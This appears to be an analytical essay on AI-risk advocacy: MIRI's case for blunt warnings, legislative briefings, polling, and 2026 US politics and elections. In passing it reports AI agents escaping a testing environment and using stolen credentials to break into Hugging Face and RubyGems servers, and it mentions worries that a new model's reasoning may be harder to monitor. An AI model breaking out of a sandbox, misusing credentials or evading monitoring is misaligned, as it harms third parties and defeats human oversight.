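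Nate Soares, MIRI's president, described in 2025 a dinner with an elected official. Soares had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argued that people take a warning more seriously when the speaker doesn't seem ashamed of it. The story illustrates his argument well, but Soares could not name the official, and outsiders cannot check how many legislators privately agree. Sceptics had told him that politicians may just say what they think their guests want to hear.

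Soares also argued that asking for modest rules makes the danger sound small. He had advised the people drafting SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. One of them, a friend of his, thought the veto proved this advice wrong, since a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought it proved him right. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had talked about AI regulation as a burden on innovation or a gift to big companies, which he took as a sign that they had not understood it to be about everyone dying. He hardly blamed them, because he thought people who really expected extinction would ask for more than annual reports.

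Soares admitted that the same events fitted both views. Newsom signed a narrower bill a year later, which fits the friend's view somewhat better. Soares could answer that his goal was never to pass a weak law.

The third argument is about trust. Listeners who discover that an advocate has been hiding something will discount what the advocate says next. Soares thought they often sense it earlier, because the mismatch between what the advocate fears and what the advocate asks for seems "fishy". The suspicious reaction to the congressional fellowships, whose funding was public but little noticed, gives this some support.

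But some people sound mild without hiding anything. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and says so is being as candid as Soares, but will sound much less alarming. Soares says that by cowardice he means leaving things out, not speaking gently. Some LessWrong commenters on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* agreed that advocates should not seem ashamed of their views, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience does not find it obvious.

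### MIRI decides to say it

MIRI has tested plain speech for longer than any other organisation in the field. After years of writing technical papers, it concluded that researchers would probably not learn to control superintelligent machines in time. It had also become somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI "for a very long time", according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). MIRI made public communication and policy its main work. It said it expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, about as much as in earlier years.

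On 29 May, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy that stated its aim in the heading "Shut it Down". Gretta Duleba, its communications manager, wrote that people had repeatedly advised her to be more diplomatic, stay within the Overton window (the ideas that politicians can support without seeming extreme) and save her credibility. She gave three reasons for declining. Plenty of organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. Audiences could recognise political manipulation and were tired of it. The measures MIRI wanted were also so drastic that governments would adopt them only if they understood the full danger.

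Duleba accepted that officials might stop inviting MIRI for a while, but thought it would at least keep a reputation for being straightforward. MIRI otherwise planned a fairly conventional campaign of interviews, a new website and a short book, aimed at policymakers, their advisers (especially those with experience in national security) and the public. It would not organise protests or try to make Yudkowsky more famous, and hoped to find another spokesperson. While working towards a shutdown, it also asked governments and companies for a more limited "off-switch", meaning the agreements and controls they would need if they later decided to stop.

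Duleba's first reason is the best one, and it depends on other groups being cautious. If every group asked only for testing, officials would never hear the case for stopping, so one blunt organisation is useful. But this is not a reason for the cautious groups to become blunt too.

### Fifty offices

To see where the two sides disagree, suppose an organisation visits 50 legislators' offices and must use the same message in all of them.

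With a mild message, 30 of the 50 offices (60%) agree to meet again. Of these, 12 (40%) adopt a small measure worth 1 point, for a total of 12 points. With a frank message, only 10 offices (20%) meet again. Four of them (40%) adopt a measure, but because they now understand the danger, they choose a stronger one worth 3 points, which also gives a total of 12.

Now suppose that the mild organisation is concealing what it really wants. There is a 50% chance that the offices find out, and if they do, half of its gains disappear. On average it can expect 9 points, halfway between 12 and 6, and the frank message wins. But the result changes easily:

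| Assumption changed | Mild total | Frank total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| 50% chance of exposure | 9 | 12 |
| 10% chance of exposure | 11.4 | 12 |
| Only 10% of offices meet the frank organisation again | 12 | 6 |
| 30% of offices meet the frank organisation again | 12 | 18 |
| Only 20% of those offices adopt the strong measure | 12 | 6 |
| The strong measure is worth 1.5 points | 12 | 6 |
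| The strong measure is worth 10 points | 12 | 40 |
| The small measure is worth nothing | 0 | 12 |

The risk of exposure matters less than the other numbers, though it gets a lot of attention in this dispute. Under these assumptions, even certain exposure would only halve the mild total. The equal adoption rates are more doubtful, because legislators usually find it harder to support a strict law than a weak one. But offices that agree to a second meeting after hearing about extinction are probably more interested than most.

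The value of the two measures matters most because people disagree about it more than about how many offices will meet again, where reasonable guesses might differ by a factor of three. Someone who agrees with MIRI that only a worldwide halt can prevent extinction will think small measures are worth almost nothing, and will prefer the frank message even if hardly anyone listens. A person who thinks routine testing would catch most dangers will see little extra value in a strong measure. Much of the disagreement about honesty therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

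An organisation can also be frank about the danger and still ask for the small measure. It would have nothing to hide, so it could not be exposed. If 45% of offices met it again and the other numbers stayed the same, it would get 9 points, as many as the mild organisation that risks exposure. An organisation may also choose to be honest when it gains nothing by it. Leahy and Alfour thought people should tell the truth about their beliefs even if this made disaster more likely.

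The example treats each office as if it could act alone, but a legislature needs a majority, and four committed members rarely pass anything. It also ignores everyone else who visits the same offices. Suppose a second, milder group would otherwise get repeat meetings at 60% of offices. It would lose 2 points if frank visitors made legislators tired of the subject and its rate fell to 50%, or gain 2 if they made it look reasonable and its rate rose to 70%.

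### What happened when people were frank

Yudkowsky took the frank message to a mass audience in an article for Time on 29 March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause. He wrote that the letter asked for too little and that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

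The next day, at a White House briefing, a reporter read out the line about everyone dying, and people laughed. Some effective altruists were angry. Wil Perkins wrote on the movement's forum that Yudkowsky was calling for nuclear strikes, and predicted that such messages would lead to terrorism against data centres or people who worked on AI. Yudkowsky had not called for nuclear strikes, but he had said countries should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce a ban. Many readers remembered the airstrikes more than anything else in the article, which made it harder for him to get people to consider the rest.

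Two months after Yudkowsky's article, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about extinction, so the article had not made the subject impossible to discuss. It may have made signing easier for them, but Hinton had begun speaking publicly in the meantime and ChatGPT was still spreading, so the article's own effect could have been large, small or negative.

ControlAI, a British campaign group whose director had worked at Conjecture, tried a more systematic approach. From late 2024 its staff asked legislators for meetings. In those meetings they explained the risk of extinction and asked the legislators to support a public statement. By May 2025 they had briefed more than 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By December more than 100 legislators had signed the statement.

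ControlAI's briefings are the best available evidence that politicians will listen to talk of extinction. It could not have collected so many names if most politicians had been as hostile as cautious advocates feared. But nobody gave a milder briefing to a similar set of legislators, so we don't know whether that would have won more support. Legislators who agreed to meet were also probably more sympathetic than those who ignored the invitation.

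The statement's demand was also more modest than the briefing might suggest. The statement mentioned extinction and described superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, but its demand was for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which the governing Labour Party had already promised. ControlAI's success is some evidence for combining a frank warning with a fairly moderate demand, but weak evidence about how legislators would respond to a demand for a worldwide halt.

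In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI published a short book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argued that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone and that governments should ban it by treaty. The book became a New York Times bestseller.

Soares had already treated the advance praise as evidence that frankness works. He and Yudkowsky had approached about seven people who worked in national security. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Most people they had a slight personal connection to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also responded well. Most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and most famous people they emailed without a prior connection did not answer.

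Soares reported the refusals, which makes this more useful than an ordinary page of blurbs. But seven is a small number, Soares had not recorded everyone he approached, and people can recommend a book as important without accepting its conclusion. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 was surprised by the praise, but pointed out that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. AI had improved a lot in those two years, and famous scientists had made the subject respectable.

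In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Prince Harry, Steve Bannon (Donald Trump's former chief strategist) and Susan Rice (Barack Obama's former national security adviser). More than 100,000 other people also signed.

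None of the three company heads who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction signed the call for a prohibition, which is unsurprising because it would have constrained them. But the call did win signatures from political opponents, such as Bannon and Rice, who agreed about little else. This counts against the fear that blunt warnings must divide people by party, at least at that time, though opponents can agree on a sentence more easily than on a bill that says who enforces the ban.

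When Soares wrote his essay, some members of Congress had praised the book in private but none would endorse it publicly. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders released a video about the dangers of AI with Yudkowsky, the field's bluntest spokesman. That would have been hard to imagine when reporters were laughing at Yudkowsky's article. By 2026 MIRI had gained attention and some access, but governments had not agreed to a halt. Rapid progress in AI was alarming the public anyway, so MIRI was not solely responsible for the change in mood.

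### Do extremists help moderates?

MIRI's defenders sometimes say that it helps more cautious groups by making them look reasonable. Jerry Pournelle had said the same about the L5 Society. Social scientists call this a radical flank effect. Extremists could also have the opposite effect and make the whole movement look unreasonable.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested it in 2022 with two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, involving 2,772 people in total. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the radical group had extreme aims or used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, but kept the moderate group the same.

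In the experiments, radical tactics increased support for the moderates, who seemed less radical by comparison and with whom participants identified more. Radical aims did not have this effect. This weakens the defence of MIRI, because its aims are radical but its methods, such as books and interviews, are not. The experiments give no reason to think that demanding a worldwide shutdown makes a request for safety tests look more attractive, though they don't show that it does any harm either.

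The study is also not a recommendation of violence. Participants gave their opinions of a group they had just read about, and the experiments did not measure whether any law passed or who got hurt. The participants were not legislators, who may know the moderate and radical groups personally and treat them as a single network.

### Speaking up inside a company

Employees of AI companies often know more about the dangers than anyone outside, and they risk losing their jobs if they say too much. Before 2026, OpenAI had several disputes over what its employees could say. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers in 2024, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the FTX Future Fund. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers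 for comments, after removing anything sensitive. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, left in October 2024 and said it had become hard to publish on everything he considered important. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that another researcher later left over similar complaints and that OpenAI denied suppressing research.

The most serious dispute followed an accident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, the independent testing group that began as part of Christiano's research centre, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

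On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said the same day that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

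A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answered several accusations:

- Korbak had followed company policy as it stood when he dealt with METR. Nobody had investigated an incident like this before, and OpenAI was writing the rules as it went along.
- Wang had access to an executive's email because she needed it for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. She once opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
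- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- None of them had leaked information to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's new Astra model might be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own work.

The last two points concern a safety method that all three had helped to promote. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs that a model is planning something harmful, but new designs could make it unreadable. The letter asked OpenAI not to make its models any harder to monitor, to keep its public promise to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and to state clearly how staff may work with those evaluators.

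OpenAI replied on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds that the company described a pattern of misconduct by the three but gave no specific reasons, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

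Outsiders cannot determine which account is right. The researchers gave a much more detailed account than OpenAI, but they had obvious reasons to present their conduct well, and OpenAI may have had evidence that it could not publish without revealing more confidential information or breaching the researchers' privacy. Both sides could also be partly right, since the researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI had not made clear, and their colleagues may still have learned that it was dangerous to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI could have reduced that danger by publishing the rule without commenting on the individuals.

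The case also differs from the one Leahy and Alfour had in mind. They wanted people to state their own beliefs in public, which does not require revealing company secrets. The letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, named after a term Wang coined, and it does not suggest that OpenAI punished anyone for signing. Stating an opinion that hundreds of colleagues share is much safer than revealing a detail about an unreleased model. But outside evaluators need such details to judge whether a model is safe, and employees who reveal them depend much more on the company's goodwill.

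## White House hostility and public alarm, 2025 to December 2026

The AI safety community lost most of its access to the White House when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. President Biden's appointees from CSET left with him, and Trump revoked the order some of them had worked on. In February Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Some lower-level staff stayed, including Paul Christiano, and Republican offices still took Horizon fellows.

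David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had made his AI "czar", led the criticism. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it was scaring people to get rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Scribner reports that Sacks, who has since left the post but still advises Trump, calls organisations linked to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules could handicap the United States. He is right that a few donors fund much of the field, but that does not make the warnings false, and the AI companies were paying for political influence too.

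The Pentagon also clashed with Anthropic in February 2026, when the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attacked effective altruism for "sanctimonious rhetoric", a phrase Forlini quotes, and accused it of trying to force the military into submission.

### State laws and new allies

Advocates had more success in the states. California passed its narrower law in 2025, and New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards, according to WYSU (2026). Many AI companies and investors wanted Congress to override such laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of Trump's budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In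 December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The industry's campaign groups consistently seek a single national framework, The Next Web (2026) reports.

The safety community needed allies to win 99 votes. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had opposed the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, turned against it partly because it threatened her state's law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. Other conservatives objected to Congress overruling the states, and unions worried about jobs. That September, parents testified at a Senate hearing that their children had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots.

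These allies made the cause much harder to dismiss as the hobby of a few rich donors, but most of them were not worried about extinction. The L5 Society had been in a similar position during the Moon Treaty fight, when its larger allies mainly cared about the seabed. These AI allies' support was also conditional. In March 2026 Blackburn released a draft national AI law that would override state laws, according to *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a post for people working in AI safety.

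### From July to September 2026

OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents on 21 July. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) puts the number of agents at more than 1,200. Two days after the disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the break-in as his reason. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a version of another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, the same day.

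On 28 July employees of the leading American AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to deliberately slow the automation of AI development. More than 1,100 people signed, though Wang of the Stanford Review puts the number at 1,300. Three chief executives had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but now many of the people who built the systems were asking for a specific policy.

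The news then came quickly in September:

- **Tuesday 8 September.** Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.
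- **Wednesday 9 September.** Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, had agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that this was "not unreasonable".
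- **Thursday 10 September.** The New York Times reported that Anthropic had stopped several scientists' efforts that could have led to biological weapons.
- **Friday 11 September.** The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked another software service, RubyGems, two months before Hugging Face.
- **Saturday and Sunday, 12–13 September.** Sam Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year "given everything happening with safety". Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down.
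- **Monday 14 September.** Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not be taking over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".
- **By Tuesday 15 September.** Trump had compared fears of AI to the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. The Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary Emil Michael had told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

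The newspaper reports and the executives' remarks come from *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), which calls the result "mass panic".

Effective altruism was an easier target than Coxon, Hinton or the companies. Forlini points out that about 70% of its members lean left and that some have argued for open borders, which gave the administration material for a culture war. Attacking the movement also let officials reject the warning without explaining why more than 1,100 employees of AI companies were wrong. It's less clear whether this worked. Forlini cites a Politico poll to note that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the campaign began. But the poll ran on 13–15 September, while Trump was still making his remarks, and one poll cannot show a trend.

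### The polls

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes that poll. The other figures below come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and two YouGov articles, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

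| Poll | Date and sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 US adults online | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate: 63% in all |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026, US adults nationally | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very and 35% somewhat concerned: 73% in all |
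| YouGov | 2023 and 2026, US liberals and conservatives | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | Liberals rose from 42% to 61%, conservatives went from 45% to 44% |
| YouGov | 18–21 September 2026, US adults | Are the risks of AI very serious? | Yes: 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |

The totals depend partly on how the pollsters grouped the answers. People who are "somewhat concerned" about human survival may rarely think about it. The Politico total similarly includes people who saw only a moderate risk, but 37% chose one of the two stronger answers, which is remarkable for a claim that sounded like science fiction a few years ago.

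Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, and 52% chose people using AI to do harm, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Misuse by people is a more conventional fear than Eliezer Yudkowsky's fear of runaway machines, which suggests that many of the 73% were not endorsing the community's central argument.

In 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried than liberals that AI would end humanity. By 2026 the worry had become noticeably more common on the left. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters agreed that AI was "good enough" and companies should pause development.

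Trump's voters were far from united in believing the danger was a hoax. But if concern keeps growing only on the left, Republican politicians will have little reason to defy the president over it, and the advocates' influence may rise and fall with the Democratic Party's. Cautious advocates had feared this kind of polarisation. The administration's closeness to the AI industry is a more likely cause than blunt warnings, because it gave liberals a partisan reason to distrust AI and conservatives a reason to defend it. The warnings alone probably did not cause the polarisation, since people of both parties heard them.

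### What changed people's minds

Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, asks why a post by Coxon, a junior researcher, had such an effect when Bostrom, Hawking and Yudkowsky had made the same claim for years. It did so partly because Coxon was an insider. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) describes the post as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from within the industry, so readers could not easily dismiss it as one man's eccentricity.

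The polls give this explanation some support. In Quinnipiac's survey, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People often distrust a company but still believe it when it admits its product is dangerous.

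Public opinion of AI was already poor before Coxon resigned. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, four months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. By then most Americans had seen what AI could do, and many had reasons to dislike it that were unrelated to extinction. None of these polls asked the same question about extinction just before and just after 8 September, so they can't measure how many people Coxon persuaded.

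Visible progress in AI, and accidents involving it, probably did most to make people receptive. Insiders then turned extinction from a philosophical argument into front-page news. Advocates probably changed fewer minds directly, but their years of work had produced the arguments Coxon repeated and the organisations that helped employees publish a letter a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. A weakness of this explanation is that conservatives saw the same progress and accidents but became no more worried. Whom people trusted must have affected what they concluded from the evidence.

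### Campaign money and the November elections

Both sides had started spending on the midterm elections long before September. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise unlimited sums), had raised more than $100 million by June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Its main donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. One Democratic primary in New York drew more than $29 million for and against Alex Bores, who had co-sponsored the state's AI safety act.

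On the other side, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes a bipartisan nonprofit tied to three PACs. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved in AI politics, reports that Anthropic first gave the nonprofit $20 million and later doubled that. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) found that safety groups and individual donors, including researchers at OpenAI and at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had spent $48 million by mid-October. Brockman had meanwhile withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

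Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi he had donated because he did not want AI companies to repeat what the cryptocurrency industry did in 2024. That industry had spent heavily against its critics and frightened candidates into silence. Political giving was unusual for a community that had spent a decade quietly advising officials.

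Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Gage's count of federal filings up to 6 November divides the AI money into three groups:

| Group | What it wanted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's network | One national law and light regulation | Lost its three competitive bets, but won safe seats and one Florida seat |
| Public First's network | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | Four Democrats won, four Republicans lost and one won |
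| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | To make the industry's money a liability for candidates | All 11 of their targets lost |

The third group had a perfect record. Because Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, was on both organisations' lists, they defeated ten different people in total. Nine were Republicans, in a terrible year for their party. The national swing cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles.

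Party explains most of the other results too. Excluding Leading the Future's safe seats, Gage lists results for 13 candidates backed by its network or Public First's. Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of them. The results are therefore weak evidence that voters punished candidates for opposing AI safety laws. Public First called them "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The industry did waste a lot of money, as White (2026) also concluded in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

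In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in key races, and *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) notes that the industry won only one of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. These votes were about building sites and local costs, so they are not evidence of voters' views on superintelligence.

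The community made at least one firm gain in the elections when Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat in San Francisco with Public First's support. But the advocates' attempt to remain bipartisan went badly. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, so fewer Republicans in the new Congress will owe them anything.

### Accusations of coordination and self-interest

Wang, writing in a conservative student newspaper at Stanford, argued that effective altruists had planned the summer's alarm. *Pacing the Frontier* had help from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, and Wang traced both to the movement. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for a charity that had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Lieu and Obernolte had both taken campaign donations from Anthropic.

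These connections are real, and the letter was somewhat less spontaneous than it may have looked, but they don't show that anyone planned the alarm. No charity played a part when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Lieu introduced his bill five days before the letter appeared. Some of the links are also weak. Wang counts the Roots of Progress Institute, where Guidelight's other leader had worked, as part of the movement, though it is better known for promoting technological progress. The letter itself named the two nonprofits, and advocates of all kinds organise petitions after an accident.

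Goertzel (2026) makes a more specific accusation against Coxon in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, arguing that he was a worried effective altruist before he worked on large AI models and that he timed his exit for effect. The evidence includes a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. Goertzel took that figure from a critical research group's reading of the foundation's filings. He is not neutral, because he has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, but he accepts that Coxon's fear seems sincere.

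If Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon's testimony is weaker evidence that the work itself alarms people, because someone who was already worried when he joined may have learned little from the job. It is still evidence of what people inside the companies say to each other, and Hubinger confirmed that part while still employed at one. According to reports Goertzel summarises, Coxon also left two months before his shares vested, so if he wanted publicity, he gave up a lot of money for it.

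Wimbish and Dayen, in the left-leaning American Prospect, suspected the companies' motives instead. Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money very quickly, so a slowdown might suit them financially. Amodei had suggested letting the biggest companies coordinate their pace, and they appeared to be setting up a standards body together, which the article called a cartel. Wimbish and Dayen wanted governments to use existing laws instead of panicking. Ball similarly complained that the industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate and that journalists assumed the people who build AI must know best.

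Self-interest explains the companies' proposals better than it explains their warnings. A company that wanted permission to cooperate with its rivals could ask for it without telling customers that its product might kill them. Altman also gave up a chance to raise money that year, but Anthropic did not, and went public in November. It is sensible to check any rule the companies propose for advantages to themselves, and to judge the danger on other evidence. Ball is right that building a system does not make someone an expert on its effect on civilisation, but Hinton had already left Google when he endorsed Hubinger's estimate.

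### Too close to the companies

The last criticism came largely from people who shared the community's fears. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. A day earlier, on 18 November, the Center for AI Safety had organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promises to pause on its own if necessary. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Amodei had signed the same organisation's statement on extinction three years earlier.

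Nate Soares of MIRI gave an example in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). A television interviewer had asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject and claimed that Coxon had not mainly been criticising Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Amodei's closest approach to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares had asked people for years to state their fears plainly, and Amodei, the head of the company most associated with AI safety, seemed reluctant to do so.

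Money makes the problem worse. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, expects many employees who are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement to become millionaires or billionaires through the share sale. If they give generously, much of the AI safety field's future funding will depend on the share price of a company the field is supposed to scrutinise. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the political fight over AI mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's donation may be used only for policy education.

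According to Soares, the companies usually defend themselves by saying that nobody can stop the race, so it is better for careful people to be in it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy to help shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude, discusses whether to join such a company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Events in 2026 gave the companies' defence some support. Worried employees put pressure on Brockman over his donation, signed the July letter and, in Hubinger's case, publicly contradicted their employer's reassuring tone. If everyone who feared AI had refused to work at these companies, no insiders would have raised these concerns.

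But the critics want companies to stop building more powerful systems, and worried employees have not yet made any company do so. A community can learn things from its contacts inside a company and still be a poor judge of whether that company should exist. The field's verdict on Anthropic would be easier to trust if more of the field's money came from people with no stake in the answer.

### Forty-two senators

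In November, LessWrong contributor Oz Amram (2026) listed, in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Amram gave the top grade to Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the Senate leadership, for writing that the most advanced models "pose risks for all of humanity today".

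The figure of 120 is rough and could be well off. Claude graded the statements first, then Amram checked those of nearly all the senators but was less thorough with the House. Making a statement is also much easier than casting a vote. Even so, reporters laughed at the idea in 2023, and members of Congress now say similar things under their own names.

Forty-two senators are not enough to pass a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future likes to point out, and then Trump's signature. The main proposals in November were these:

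- **The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act**, introduced two days after the Hugging Face disclosure.
- **The AI Incident Reporting Act**, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act and a draft Senate bill on the most advanced AI.
- **Blackburn's draft**, which would override state laws.
- **A ban on superintelligence** from Senator Bernie Sanders, who had appeared in a video with Yudkowsky, and Congressman Greg Casar.

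Ethanelasky, who had just attended a policy conference in Washington, thought Congress might pass a bipartisan safety bill in its next session. Most of the proposals were much weaker than the pause that 48% of Politico's respondents favoured, and only the Sanders and Casar bill was close to what MIRI wanted. Congressional staff were still deciding on the details, and many wanted to hear from people in AI safety because they did not know whom else to trust.

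Some of those details could hurt the community. Several drafts would have the government license independent organisations to test AI models. According to ethanelasky, people involved in the drafting had suggested conditions such as allowing only for-profit companies, making evaluators wait before hiring former employees of AI companies, and barring anyone who takes money from funders with ties to those companies. The last condition might exclude any group that Coefficient Giving supports, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check ethanelasky's account because the conversations were confidential.
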